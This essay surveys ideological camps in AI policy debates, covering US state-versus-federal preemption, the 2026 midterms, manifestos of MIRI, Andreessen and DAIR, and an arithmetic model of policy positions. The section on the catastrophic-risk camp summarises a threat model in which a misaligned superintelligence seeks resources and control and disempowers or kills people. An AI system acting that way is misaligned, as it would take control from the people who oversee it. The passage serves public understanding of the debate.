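# Ideological Coalitions and Rivalry in AI Policy Debates

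## What the dispute over AI policy is about

AI governance means the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that steer how people research, develop, release and use artificial intelligence, and the study of them. This definition is close to the one in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and it covers both a company's rule about testing a model before release and an act of Congress. The political dispute is narrower. It concerns who may build and release powerful systems, what checks they must accept, and which level of government sets the rules.

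Proposals on who may build AI range from a ban to no restriction. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban the development of "superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms people across the board, according to Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. Licensing, a less restrictive option, would require developers to get a government's permission to train or release models above some threshold. Mehlman and Perault (2024) recount in *How AI Is Changing Tech Policy Politics in Washington* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, both floated the idea of a federal agency for AI in 2023. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, liked the general idea of an AI regulator but distrusted licences because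 he expected the biggest companies to capture any agency that issued them.

Checks are the conditions that governments place on those who do build AI. SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, would have required developers of large models to submit safety plans, undergo independent audits and accept liability for harms. New York City already requires bias audits of software that employers use in hiring. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) cites both measures, which have little in common except that they require audits. The California bill aimed to prevent disasters from the most advanced models, while the New York rule aims to prevent discrimination by ordinary ones, so a person can favour either without supporting the other.

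People who agree that AI needs more oversight can still disagree about which level of government should provide it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports on a December 2026 panel in Washington that included three such people. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, wanted one national standard. He pointed out that some online-safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they can use to do it, and he argued that inconsistent rules fall hardest on small firms. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, replied that the states had stepped in because Congress had not. He objected to a proposal that would stop them from acting for three years, which he called "a lifetime in AI." Alan Butler, who runs a privacy group, wanted Congress to pass legislation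 that matched the strongest protections states had already written.

### Camps, worldviews and positions

Five outlooks recur in these arguments. The catastrophic-risk camp, commonly known as "AI safety", holds that advanced AI could kill or disempower much of humanity and wants strong precautions. The accelerationist camp holds that faster development is the greater good and that most new regulation does harm. The present-harms camp, or "AI ethics", gives priority to existing damage from discrimination, surveillance, labour exploitation and corporate power. Supporters of the normal-technology view think AI is transformative in the way electricity was, spreads slowly, and needs ordinary regulation. The populist camp, which has right and left wings, sees AI as a threat that a wealthy elite is imposing on workers, families and communities.

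Other writers divide the debate differently. Tran uses three camps, a scheme she credits to the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and groups the normal-technology scholars with those who worry most about bias and corporate concentration. Justen, in *A guide to the AI tribes*, denies that the normal-technology view is a camp, since nobody is holding conferences or lobbying on its behalf. He discloses that the journalism centre where he works takes money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that is also one of the main funders of AI safety work. He also warns that knowing someone's camp does not tell you their exact beliefs. Many people fit two camps or none.

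A worldview is a linked set of beliefs about what AI will become, what matters most, and who can be trusted to steer it. A position is support for or opposition to a specific policy, such as licensing, audits or a federal override of state laws. "Advanced AI may escape human control" belongs to a worldview, and "California should require safety plans" is a position. A person's worldview is not enough to infer their positions, though *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) comes close to treating it as enough. It pairs each story about AI's future with a stance on governance, so that advocates worried about extinction push for centralised control, accelerationists reject regulation, and some critical scholars see reform as futile.

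Facts alone do not settle the disagreement between the two sides. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) uses the drafting of the European Union's AI Act as an example. The participants had the same technical benchmarks, civil-society reports and industry impact assessments, but variously favoured prohibition, rules graded by risk, phased regulation and voluntary governance. The paper presents this as a stylised case for a formal model, not as evidence of what motivated the participants, but the pattern is easy to recognise. According to the paper, promotion-minded people focus on the likeliest scenarios and the downsides of delay, so they give less weight to a report of a rare but terrible failure.

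### Who makes the rules in the United States

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most binding AI rules in the United States come from the states. In 2025, legislators introduced AI bills in all fifty states and enacted measures in forty, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count reported by LexisNexis (2025). The tech trade group CCIA, which opposes this patchwork of state laws, counted 1,134 bills and 131 enactments that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

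Federal preemption could override those laws. It means that a federal rule displaces state laws on the same matter, and it rests on the clause of the Constitution that makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes two kinds. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation states that it displaces state law. According to *Preemption*, a guide from the National Association of Attorneys General, it is implied when the federal text is silent but a court finds a conflict, either because nobody could obey both laws or because the state law frustrates the federal law's purpose.

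The scope of a preemption clause matters as much as whether there is one. A federal law can set a ceiling, which bars states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them demand more but not less. The leading House bill in 2026, the FRONTIER Act, began closer to a ceiling. It would have barred states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on the developers of the largest models. In November its Democratic co-author, Representative Lori Trahan, proposed turning the clause into a floor. Industry groups wanted the bill to give them a single rulebook, and a floor might leave them with different rules in each of the fifty states.

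A president can instruct the federal government by executive order without Congress, but an order is not a statute. Donald Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws works indirectly. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge such laws in court, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. Lawyers at DWT (2025) thought states were certain to contest any concrete step. Butler's privacy group denies that a president has the authority to cancel state laws. No court had settled the matter by May 2026, when Colorado, facing suits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI, replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's retreat suggests that a legal threat can change state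 law without anyone winning a case, though the state may have had other reasons.

Elections decide who holds these powers, and most money from outside the campaigns reaches them through super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend without limit on elections, but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It must report its donors. Super PACs date from 2010, when the Supreme Court allowed unlimited corporate and union spending on elections and a related case extended the reasoning to committees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections*. Federal law bars an AI company from contributing to a candidate for Congress, but the company can fund a super PAC that runs advertisements praising the candidate or attacking an opponent.

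### From ChatGPT to the 2026 elections

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI policy stopped being a specialist subject within months. On 22 March 2023, according to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Musk had helped to fund, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. No pause followed. A shorter statement from another non-profit soon ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, two of OpenAI's main competitors. Justen describes a backlash from present-harms researchers, who asked why speculative dangers were getting the attention, and from accelerationists, who dismissed the dangers as fantasy.

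In 2024 legislative activity moved to the states. Colorado passed its AI Act. California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed it. He then convened a group of experts, whose recommendations shaped SB 53, which California enacted in 2025. Tran calls SB 53 a compromise among the camps because it acknowledges catastrophic risk, protects whistleblowers and sets up a fund for public computing, but places lighter requirements on developers than SB 1047 did. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and other large companies opposed it.

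Washington responded in 2025 by trying to stop states from regulating AI. House Republicans put a ten-year block on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to remove it. Fortune (2025) quoted Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, complaining that Congress was incapable of regulating AI yet "quite capable of failing to act while also banning states from acting". A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in the autumn. Trump then issued his executive order, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

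By then AI had become an election issue. Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that local opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on, helped shape key races in the midterms of 3 November 2026. Two rival networks of AI donors, one favouring stricter rules and the other lighter ones, spent more than $50 million each. Democrats won both chambers of Congress and six more governorships. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the poll combined the two subjects, it does not distinguish voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about human extinction. The new House will meet in January 2027 with the FRONTIER Act still in revision.

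### Bannon and Warren

Steve Bannon was Trump's chief White House strategist and now hosts a podcast for the populist right. Elizabeth Warren is a Democratic senator from Massachusetts and one of the left's best-known critics of large corporations. In 2025 both opposed a federal block on state AI laws.

Their reasons overlapped only in part. While the Senate was debating the tax bill, a conservative activist went on Bannon's show to urge viewers to phone their senators against "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", AP reported. When Trump signed his order in December, Bannon complained that "tech bros" were turning the president's own voters against him while enriching themselves. In a letter to fellow Democrats, Warren and Senator Ed Markey also called the block a giveaway to Big Tech, but they wanted to keep protections against online harm to children, deepfakes, rising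 electricity prices, algorithmic discrimination and dangerous workplace technology (Markey and Warren, 2025). Most of these concerns come from the present-harms camp, while Bannon's complaint was about who influences the president.

So people with different worldviews can take the same position. People who share a goal can also support opposite policies. Nearly everyone in Washington wants to "beat China", Justen observes, and people invoke that aim to argue both for strict limits on chip exports and for selling chips freely. Right-wing populism doesn't lead to Bannon's conclusion everywhere, either. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches in 33 parliaments, found that radical-right parties joined conservatives and liberals in promoting AI, although earlier research had repeatedly linked exposure to automation with support for radical-right parties.

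Opposition to the block united people with very different politics, from Sanders and union leaders to religious conservatives, Bannon and the Republican representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. They agreed on what to stop, but when Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at an event in Washington in September 2026, their remedies had almost nothing in common. Sanders wanted legislation and binding international rules, while Bannon wanted Trump to act alone and spoke of "quarantining" China. Mehlman and Perault had noted a similarly odd pairing in 2024, when a British parliamentary report cited the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and an anti-monopoly think tank side by side, both warning that big AI companies might use talk of risk to write rules in their own favour. Mehlman and Perault did not know whether such alliances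 would last.

It remains unclear when opponents stop arguing with each other and just try to win. After the Senate vote, Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that had opposed the block, still described the quarrel on the right as one about means. Everyone wanted to beat China, he said, and they had "different prescriptions for doing so". Six months later, Bannon was calling the same quarrel "by far the most brutal fight in Washington" (Mitchell 2026, *Inside 'the Most Brutal Fight in Washington'*). Two remarks by men of different temperaments do not establish a trend, but Bannon's description, unlike Cochrane's, leaves very little room for one side to persuade the other.

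## Competing pictures of the AI future

People can share one part of a worldview, such as its forecast, and disagree about the rest. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that in October 2023, those who wanted to pause AI and those who opposed any limits on it agreed that AI would decide civilisation's fate. A separate group of critics, many of them academics, dismissed both as "AI hype".

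| Worldview | What AI will become | What matters most | Where harm comes from | How much control people have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk | Systems more capable than people, perhaps within years | Human survival | AI with goals that conflict with ours, and the developers racing to build it | Some, for a short time |
| Accelerationist | An engine of growth with no upper limit | Abundance and achievement | Regulation, stagnation and pessimism | Plenty, if governments leave builders alone |
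| Present-harms | Whatever its owners and funders make of it | Justice for the people AI is used on | Companies and other powerful institutions | Communities can refuse or reshape it |
| Normal-technology | A powerful tool that spreads over decades | Resilience, and keeping people in charge | Accidents, misuse and inequality, as with earlier technologies | Plenty, through existing institutions |
| Populist | A way to replace workers and weaken families | Work, family and community | A wealthy elite and the politicians who help it | Plenty, if voters organise against that elite |

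### The catastrophic-risk camp

The camp that most fears advanced AI grew out of a group that was eager for it. Justen traces the camp to the Extropians, a mid-1990s internet mailing list whose members wanted technology to remove the biological and political limits on human life. Among them were Nick Bostrom, who later wrote *Superintelligence*, Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a teenager. Around 1998 Yudkowsky declared that reaching the singularity, the point at which machine intelligence surpasses ours, as fast as possible was "the Interim Meaning of Life", because he expected it to end people's suffering. By 2001 he was working on how to design a benevolent AI. He never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants development to stop.

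Yudkowsky kept his forecast of superhuman AI but stopped assuming that it would be good for people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of his work, set out this view in its 2025 statement *The Problem*. As Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise it in *The Stories We Govern By*, a superintelligent system whose goals differ from ours would seek resources and control, and would disempower or kill people either deliberately or as a side-effect. Nobody has to intend this, since AI companies are already trying to make their models pursue goals because such models are economically useful. MIRI thinks that laboratories are not taking the problem seriously, and it wants governments to agree on an international "off switch" for the most advanced AI development.

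Others reached a similar forecast through effective altruism, a movement that began among Oxford philosophers and aims to use evidence to do the most good. Its members first focused on extreme poverty. Many then came to believe that future people matter as much as present ones, a view known as longtermism. Because extinction would prevent every future life, longtermists place great value on even a modest reduction in its probability. By 2019, Justen writes, the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the century.

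Coefficient Giving, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, provides most of the movement's money. Its principal donor is the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The foundation was slow to accept the movement's argument. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a sharp critique of Yudkowsky's institute in 2012, and the foundation made advanced AI an official priority only in 2016. It has since spent more than $530 million on the cause. After 2023 the camp grew well beyond this network, as eminent AI scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined it. Its concerns also widened to include mass job loss, child safety and the growing power of AI companies.

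The camp's deepest split is over whether to build frontier AI (the most capable models) in order to make it safe. The question predates today's companies. In 2010 Yudkowsky himself introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel, who gave them their first major investment within weeks. In 2021 seven senior employees left OpenAI, reportedly because they distrusted its leadership on safety, and founded Anthropic.

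Anthropic's defenders, many of them close to Coefficient Giving, argue that some safety research requires access to the most advanced models, that a careful company can make commitments its competitors feel pressure to match, and that it can warn governments when something goes wrong. Critics, many of them close to Yudkowsky, reply that one more company at the frontier brings the danger nearer whatever its intentions, and they call Anthropic hypocritical. Which side is right depends largely on how fast the other companies would have advanced without Anthropic, which nobody can observe. Financial and professional ties also complicate the argument. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, though he reportedly moved a stake worth more than $500 million into a separate non-profit vehicle in early 2025, and Karnofsky joined the company that January. These ties don't refute the case for building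 advanced models, but they give some of its advocates an interest in its being right.

In 2026 some AI companies began to speak more like their critics. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2", which set out five elements that AI legislation should include and listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter from the catastrophic-risk side, described the essay in *AI #197*. He also reported that OpenAI had published a record of how well its models predict text before further training, had proposed that the industry use this measure to help pace development, and had agreed to accept some form of embedded outside evaluators.

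These steps did not satisfy everyone. On the day Anthropic went public in November, Mowshowitz's *AI #195* also listed a protest at the company and lawsuits intended to make AI companies stop. By then, people in the dispute were using a new word, "handoverism", for the idea of giving the future over to AI systems. Critics accused Anthropic of planning this, and Amodei replied at length on Twitter, according to *AI #196*. Mowshowitz thought the company had no plan at all.

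He sees the handover problem as a reason not to build superintelligence even if researchers learn to align it, or make it reliably pursue what people want. He argues that strong pressures would push people to hand over power to such systems, and that every known way of resisting looks worse. Unlike MIRI's argument, this one would still hold if alignment turned out to be easy. But it assumes that nobody will think of a better arrangement, and at the end of 2026 people had only recently begun to discuss the alternatives seriously.

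### The accelerationist camp

Effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", took shape on Twitter in late 2022 under a name chosen to mock effective altruism. Its best-known founder, who posted anonymously as BasedBeffJezos, argued that the universe has a thermodynamic bias towards civilisations that capture and use more energy, and that people should further this tendency. He saw AI as the next step and thought intelligence might have to leave biology behind to spread to the stars. He called himself a "post-humanist". We can at most learn from physics where the universe is heading, so he needed a separate argument that we ought to help it get there.

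Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, made an economic version of the camp's case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argued that everything good depends on growth, which has only three sources: population, natural resources and technology. Technology is the only one that can last, he reasoned, because populations are shrinking in the developed world and natural resources are limited. He called the combination of technology and markets the "techno-capital machine", borrowing from the philosopher Nick Land. In his view, AI adds intelligence to this machine, which makes every other problem easier to solve.

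In the manifesto, Andreessen concludes that people need not fear for their jobs, because technology raises productivity, wages follow productivity, and human wants are infinite. He also concludes that slowing AI causes deaths, and wrote that allowing deaths which AI could have prevented "is a form of murder". This argument counts the deaths that delay would cause but not any that haste might cause. He could leave those out because he did not believe the forecast of catastrophe, so the argument fails for anyone who does.

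In the manifesto's section headed "The Enemy", Andreessen wrote that his enemies were "not bad people – but rather bad ideas", and he described a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" against technology. He said the campaign operated under names including "existential risk", "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "sustainability". This put the catastrophic-risk and present-harms camps on the same side, although they often disagree. His enemies also included central planning and the precautionary principle, the rule that one should hold back a technology until there is good reason to think it safe. He also named monopolies and regulatory capture, which many of his opponents dislike too.

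Andreessen hoped to convert the people who held these ideas, but he attributed their views to resentment and bitterness rather than to reasons that might be good. He ended with a list of "patron saints" that ran from Adam Smith and Ada Lovelace to BasedBeffJezos, Land and Filippo Marinetti, the founder of Italian Futurism.

Andreessen and BasedBeffJezos want the same policy but hope for different futures. Andreessen insisted that the machine "works for us" and called it perhaps the most pro-human thing there is, whereas a post-humanist can accept a future in which machines carry on without people. Accelerationists also disagree about how fast things will go. *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, took seriously the possibility that superintelligence might come soon. But it rejected *AI 2040*, a scenario whose preferred plan is for the United States and China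 to delay superintelligence until that year, as a repeat of the 2023 pause proposal. Although the newsletter wants faster growth, it thought these advocates of slowing AI had overestimated how much growth AI would bring, and it could not believe the scenario's economics. The scenario has the economy growing by 50 percent in 2032 and by an average of 100 percent a year through 2037, while employment falls to 12 percent.

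According to Justen, fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at the peak in 2024. He thinks the "Tech Right", Trump's Silicon Valley supporters, adopted the outlook. They include Andreessen and David Sacks, the investor Trump made his AI and crypto czar.

### The present-harms camp and the TESCREAL critique

Researchers in universities and technology companies began to study bias in AI systems in the mid-2010s. Their 2016 findings of racial bias in facial recognition and in tools used for prison sentencing gave the field momentum. One of its leading figures, Timnit Gebru, joined Google in 2018 hoping to change the industry from within, according to an interview in Communications of the ACM. Google dismissed her in 2020 after a public dispute. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research free from the influence of large technology companies.

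DAIR's *Research philosophy* contains almost no forecasts and is mostly about whom research should serve and how to treat them. Under its principles, researchers should start from the needs of communities that AI usually neglects, pay participants for their time as they would other researchers, and put lasting relationships ahead of publication deadlines. They should also study "decision makers and tech elites", whom AI research has mostly left alone. The last principle reflects the camp's account of harm, in which AI does damage because powerful people choose what to build and others live with the results.

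DAIR blames institutions but does not see itself as powerless. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, a page about an $800,000 grant, describes the group's belief that AI is not inevitable, that its harms are preventable, and that it can be beneficial if diverse people help make it.

Like the catastrophic-risk camp, this camp has members who work inside the system and members who have left it or never joined. Developers now widely use the reformers' "model cards", short documents that describe a model and its limits. Reformers' ideas also shaped the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in 2022. Other scholars in the camp see reform as futile. Justen adds that the original researchers have merged into a wider left-leaning opposition to AI, which also objects to its use of water and energy, to copyright violations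 and to its effect on critical thinking. In his opinion, this group despises AI products more than people who think AI may end the world do. He bases that impression on social media, and he has ties to the rival camp's main funder.

Some members of this camp also argue that the other two, one of which fears artificial general intelligence (AGI) while the other celebrates it, belong to one family. AGI means AI that can match people at any intellectual task. In their 2024 article *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group together transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, whose initials form the acronym. They treat these as overlapping ideologies with roots in eugenics and a common promise of utopia through AGI. Similarly, Belsunces's *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* classes longtermism as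 a strand of cyberlibertarianism, the belief that technology and free markets bring freedom while democratic government gets in the way. Belsunces adds that promises about the far future are almost impossible to check, which helps them to keep attracting investment.

Defenders of these movements reply that the label merges distinct ideas. An effective altruist can buy malaria nets without believing in the singularity, and Karnofsky's foundation spent years doubting Yudkowsky's claims.

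The history partly supports the critics. The Extropian list brought together people who later warned about AGI and people who later built it, and an accelerationist today could agree with what Yudkowsky wrote in 1998. The critics' account fits the politics of the 2020s much less well. Andreessen put "existential risk" first among his names for the campaign he opposed, and MIRI wants governments to halt the most advanced development everywhere, which conflicts with libertarianism. The two camps' shared origins also aren't evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

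### Three manifestos compared

Oldenburg and Papyshev tried to compare the three camps systematically. They used discourse analysis, which examines how texts frame a subject, and chose one foundational text for each camp: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's manifesto and a 2022 version of DAIR's research philosophy. For each text, they asked what the future would look like, who would win and lose, how AI fit into the history of technology, and how much room there was for human choice.

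As expected, MIRI put its trust in experts and global coordination, Andreessen in markets and entrepreneurs, and DAIR in communities acting from below. Unexpectedly, all three answers were deterministic. Each treated the future as fixed unless people adopted its preferred remedy, whether a global halt, unregulated innovation or grassroots resistance.

This is a weak sense of determinism, since anyone who thinks disaster will follow unless we act also thinks action matters. Andreessen closed by quoting the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is "open, not predetermined", and DAIR holds that AI isn't inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev knew that DAIR rejects determinism, but argued that DAIR had replaced one form with another, in which unequal societies always produce unequal technology. Their evidence better supports the narrower claim that each text allows for only one kind of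 remedy.

Using one text per camp also limits what the comparison can show, and the researchers describe their study as a snapshot. The comparison cannot capture the dispute over Anthropic or the difference between Andreessen and the post-humanists. DAIR's text is about research methods, so finding any view of the future in it takes some inference. The researchers also don't claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers.

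They prefer that governments judge AI policies by observed results and revise them as they go. One objection is that nobody could revise a policy after human extinction. They answer that most AI failures so far have been visible and repeated, which gives society time to learn, as nuclear regulators did from accidents such as Three Mile Island. But they acknowledge that the comparison may not hold, since MIRI expects no second chance.

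### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made their names by exposing AI products that did not work or did harm. In April 2025 they published *AI as Normal Technology* on their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They compared AI to electricity and used "normal technology" as a description of AI today, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. A reader can therefore accept the description without the prediction.

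The prediction depends on a distinction between AI methods, applications and adoption. A better language model is an advance in methods. A tool that uses the model to read medical scans is an application, and adoption happens when hospitals reorganise their work around the tool. Each moves at its own pace, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the full economic and social effects to take decades. Meanwhile, they expect people and organisations to stay in charge, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's work. They consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent. They call their picture the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

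Given this forecast, they want policy to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, so that society can withstand failures it did not foresee. They argue that drastic measures to control superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal, because the likely harms would then be familiar ones such as inequality. They also reject the idea that technology determines its own effects. In a September 2025 guide in the newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology, they pointed out that AI companions and "AI psychosis" had surprised most observers, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections by AI had not happened.

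Narayanan has not followed the technology executives who changed their tone in 2026. In an interview with Mounk that year, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he still expected the transformation to take "decades, not months or years". He denied being a sceptic and said he was glad that people were researching existential threats. *At a glance*, an index of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from August 2026 titled "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research".

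Yascha Mounk, who conducted the interview, objected that electricity transformed the world, and that a technology on that scale "feels, in some senses, pretty abnormal". His objection is partly about what "normal" means. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong (the online forum that grew out of Yudkowsky's blog), suggested that the essay was popular because people want it to be true. That may explain the essay's readership, but it does not show that the essay is wrong.

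Recent progress does not settle the matter, because the forecast is mainly about adoption. In November Mowshowitz reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. That is striking evidence about AI methods but weak evidence about how soon hospitals will reorganise. Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, told Faster, Please! that the frontier was accelerating "really, really fast" but that companies would still take a while to restructure. It is harder to judge whether very capable AI could remove the obstacles itself, for example by redesigning a company and running the new version. Narayanan and Kapoor's timescale is more likely to hold if the obstacles are mostly trust, law and habit, which intelligence alone does not overcome.

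### The populist camp

Populists have no text comparable to Andreessen's manifesto, and Oldenburg and Papyshev did not include them. Their view of the AI future has to be pieced together from speeches, podcasts and posts. Most of these were made during fights over particular laws, so what populists oppose is clearer than what they expect.

According to Justen, distrust of large technology companies existed on the right before the current AI boom. Bannon, Greene and others have added fears about jobs, children's safety, and threats to traditional family and religious values. They blame particular people, such as the "tech bros" Bannon criticized when he complained about Trump's order. On the left, Sanders and Warren direct similar anger at corporations and billionaires.

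The populist worldview does not depend on a dramatic forecast. A worker can fear that her employer will replace her with AI, and a parent can worry about chatbots, without believing that AI will ever outthink humanity. Some populists have adopted the catastrophic forecast anyway. Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence, for example, makes sense only if superintelligence can be built. Like the present-harms camp, populists blame the powerful, but they usually claim to speak for ordinary people in general, while DAIR speaks for marginalized communities.

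Bannon and Sanders split mainly over whom to trust, with Bannon relying on the president and Sanders on legislation. There is also tension within Trump's movement, since Bannon's followers and the Tech Right both helped elect him. Justen judged the Tech Right the stronger of the two in the White House.

### Whether "beat China" is a worldview

"Beat China" is one of the most common phrases in Washington's AI debates, but Justen left "China hawks" off his list of AI tribes, though he accepts that some are sincere. He requires members of a tribe to see AI as more than a product, share core beliefs about it, feel camaraderie, and have some common infrastructure, such as events or funders. People who want to beat China don't share core beliefs about AI, because they use the phrase to support opposite policies.

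"Beat China" is not a worldview as defined here, because it identifies an adversary and a goal but doesn't forecast what AI will become. An accelerationist can adopt it because he expects AI to bring wealth and military power, while someone in the catastrophic-risk camp can adopt it because she fears what a less careful country might build. Both have to get the rest of their views about AI's future from elsewhere. The slogan fits easily into a larger view, as in Andreessen's manifesto, which devotes a paragraph to the need for America and its allies to be technologically strong.

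National rivalry can be part of a worldview when a government combines it with a view of what AI is for and who should steer it, although the slogan alone doesn't tell us what its user believes about AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev find that Trump's January 2025 executive order on AI depicts a strategic race that the United States must lead, in which regulation is mainly an obstacle. They find related pictures abroad. Chinese policy treats AI as an indispensable tool for modernising the economy and keeping society stable, and Russian policy treats it as a way to avoid dependence on Western platforms. In each of these pictures, the state should steer AI.

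## How a picture of the future becomes a policy position

A policy position on AI rests on at least three earlier judgements: a forecast of what AI will do, a view of how much each outcome matters, and an estimate of whether the government would carry out the remedy competently and honestly. Two people may both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in ten, yet one may want the government to license developers while the other wants it to stay out. They may disagree about how bad a catastrophe would be compared with slower progress, or about whether officials would do the job well.

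People seldom spell these steps out, and hardly anyone puts numbers on them. Writing them as arithmetic is still useful because it shows where two people disagree.

### The steps as arithmetic

Take one proposed rule, such as a requirement that developers test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. Someone who simply weighs benefits against costs would support the rule when

*p* × *r* × *t* × *L* + *h* > *c*

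- *p* is the chance of an AI catastrophe without the rule.
- *r* is the share of that chance the rule would remove if it worked.
- *t* is the chance that the rule works as intended.
- *L* is the loss from a catastrophe.
- *h* is the rule's benefit against present harms, such as discrimination or fraud.
- *c* is the rule's cost, including any benefits of AI that it delays.

The forecast enters mainly through *p*, values through *L*, *h* and *c*, and trust in government through *t*. *L*, *h* and *c* can be in any shared unit, since only their relative sizes matter.

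The numbers that follow are purely an illustration. Suppose the rule would remove a tenth of the risk (*r* = 0.1) and a catastrophe would be a thousand times as bad as the rule's cost (*L* = 1000, *c* = 1). Suppose also that the rule is certain to work (*t* = 1) and does nothing about present harms (*h* = 0). The left side is then 100 × *p*, so a person should support the rule if she puts the chance of catastrophe above 1 percent. Changing *p*, *t* and *h* gives different answers:

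| Person | *p* | *t* | *h* | Left side | Position when *c* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fears catastrophe and trusts the government | 10% | 1 | 0 | 10 | Supports |
| Fears catastrophe and distrusts the government | 10% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.5 | Opposes |
| Thinks catastrophe very unlikely and trusts the government | 0.5% | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | Opposes |
| Sees no chance of catastrophe and worries about present harms | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Supports |

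The two opponents arrive at the same total, although one thinks catastrophe twenty times as likely as the other does. Evidence that the agency is competent could win over the one who distrusts the government, because she would support the rule if *t* rose above 0.1. It wouldn't sway the other, who already trusts the agency and would need a reason to fear AI more. An advocate who knows only that both oppose the rule can't tell which argument to make.

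Different values move the threshold a long way. A longtermist who counts the lives of future generations might set *L* at 100,000, which would lower the threshold to 0.01 percent. Few people could confidently rule out odds of one in ten thousand, so the forecast would hardly matter. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI leads to deaths raises the threshold by raising *c*. If *c* is 20, a person could believe that AI has a 15 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and still oppose the rule.

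People who most fear an AI catastrophe may also dismiss a modest rule. Suppose someone puts the probability of catastrophe at 50 percent but thinks safety tests would remove only a thousandth of that risk. By her estimate, the tests would lower the probability by 0.05 percentage points, and she may regard them as a distraction from the halt she wants.

The formula treats *h* as certain, although a badly run agency would presumably fail to prevent discrimination too. It also doesn't easily account for a rule that backfires, for example by driving development to a less careful country. Including such a rule would require a negative *t*, and then a higher estimate of catastrophe would strengthen the case against the rule.

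Some people would reject the arithmetic altogether. A campaigner against biased hiring software may think that applicants have a right to fair treatment, regardless of the total. Narayanan and Kapoor, who attach no probabilities to their own forecast, consider a precise *p* false precision and prefer measures that build resilience to failures nobody foresaw.

### Chip exports and open models

The slogan "beat China" is a hard case for these steps because both sides of the argument over chip exports use it. Export controls limit foreign sales of the advanced chips that train AI models. Many AI safety advocates and traditional national security hawks want strict controls that deny these chips to China. Justen reports that the Tech Right wants to sell chips liberally to "entrench the American tech stack". Both sides also use the slogan in debates over domestic policy. Safety advocates have argued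 that regulation builds trust and so speeds up adoption, while the Tech Right and OpenAI have argued for letting companies proceed with little interference.

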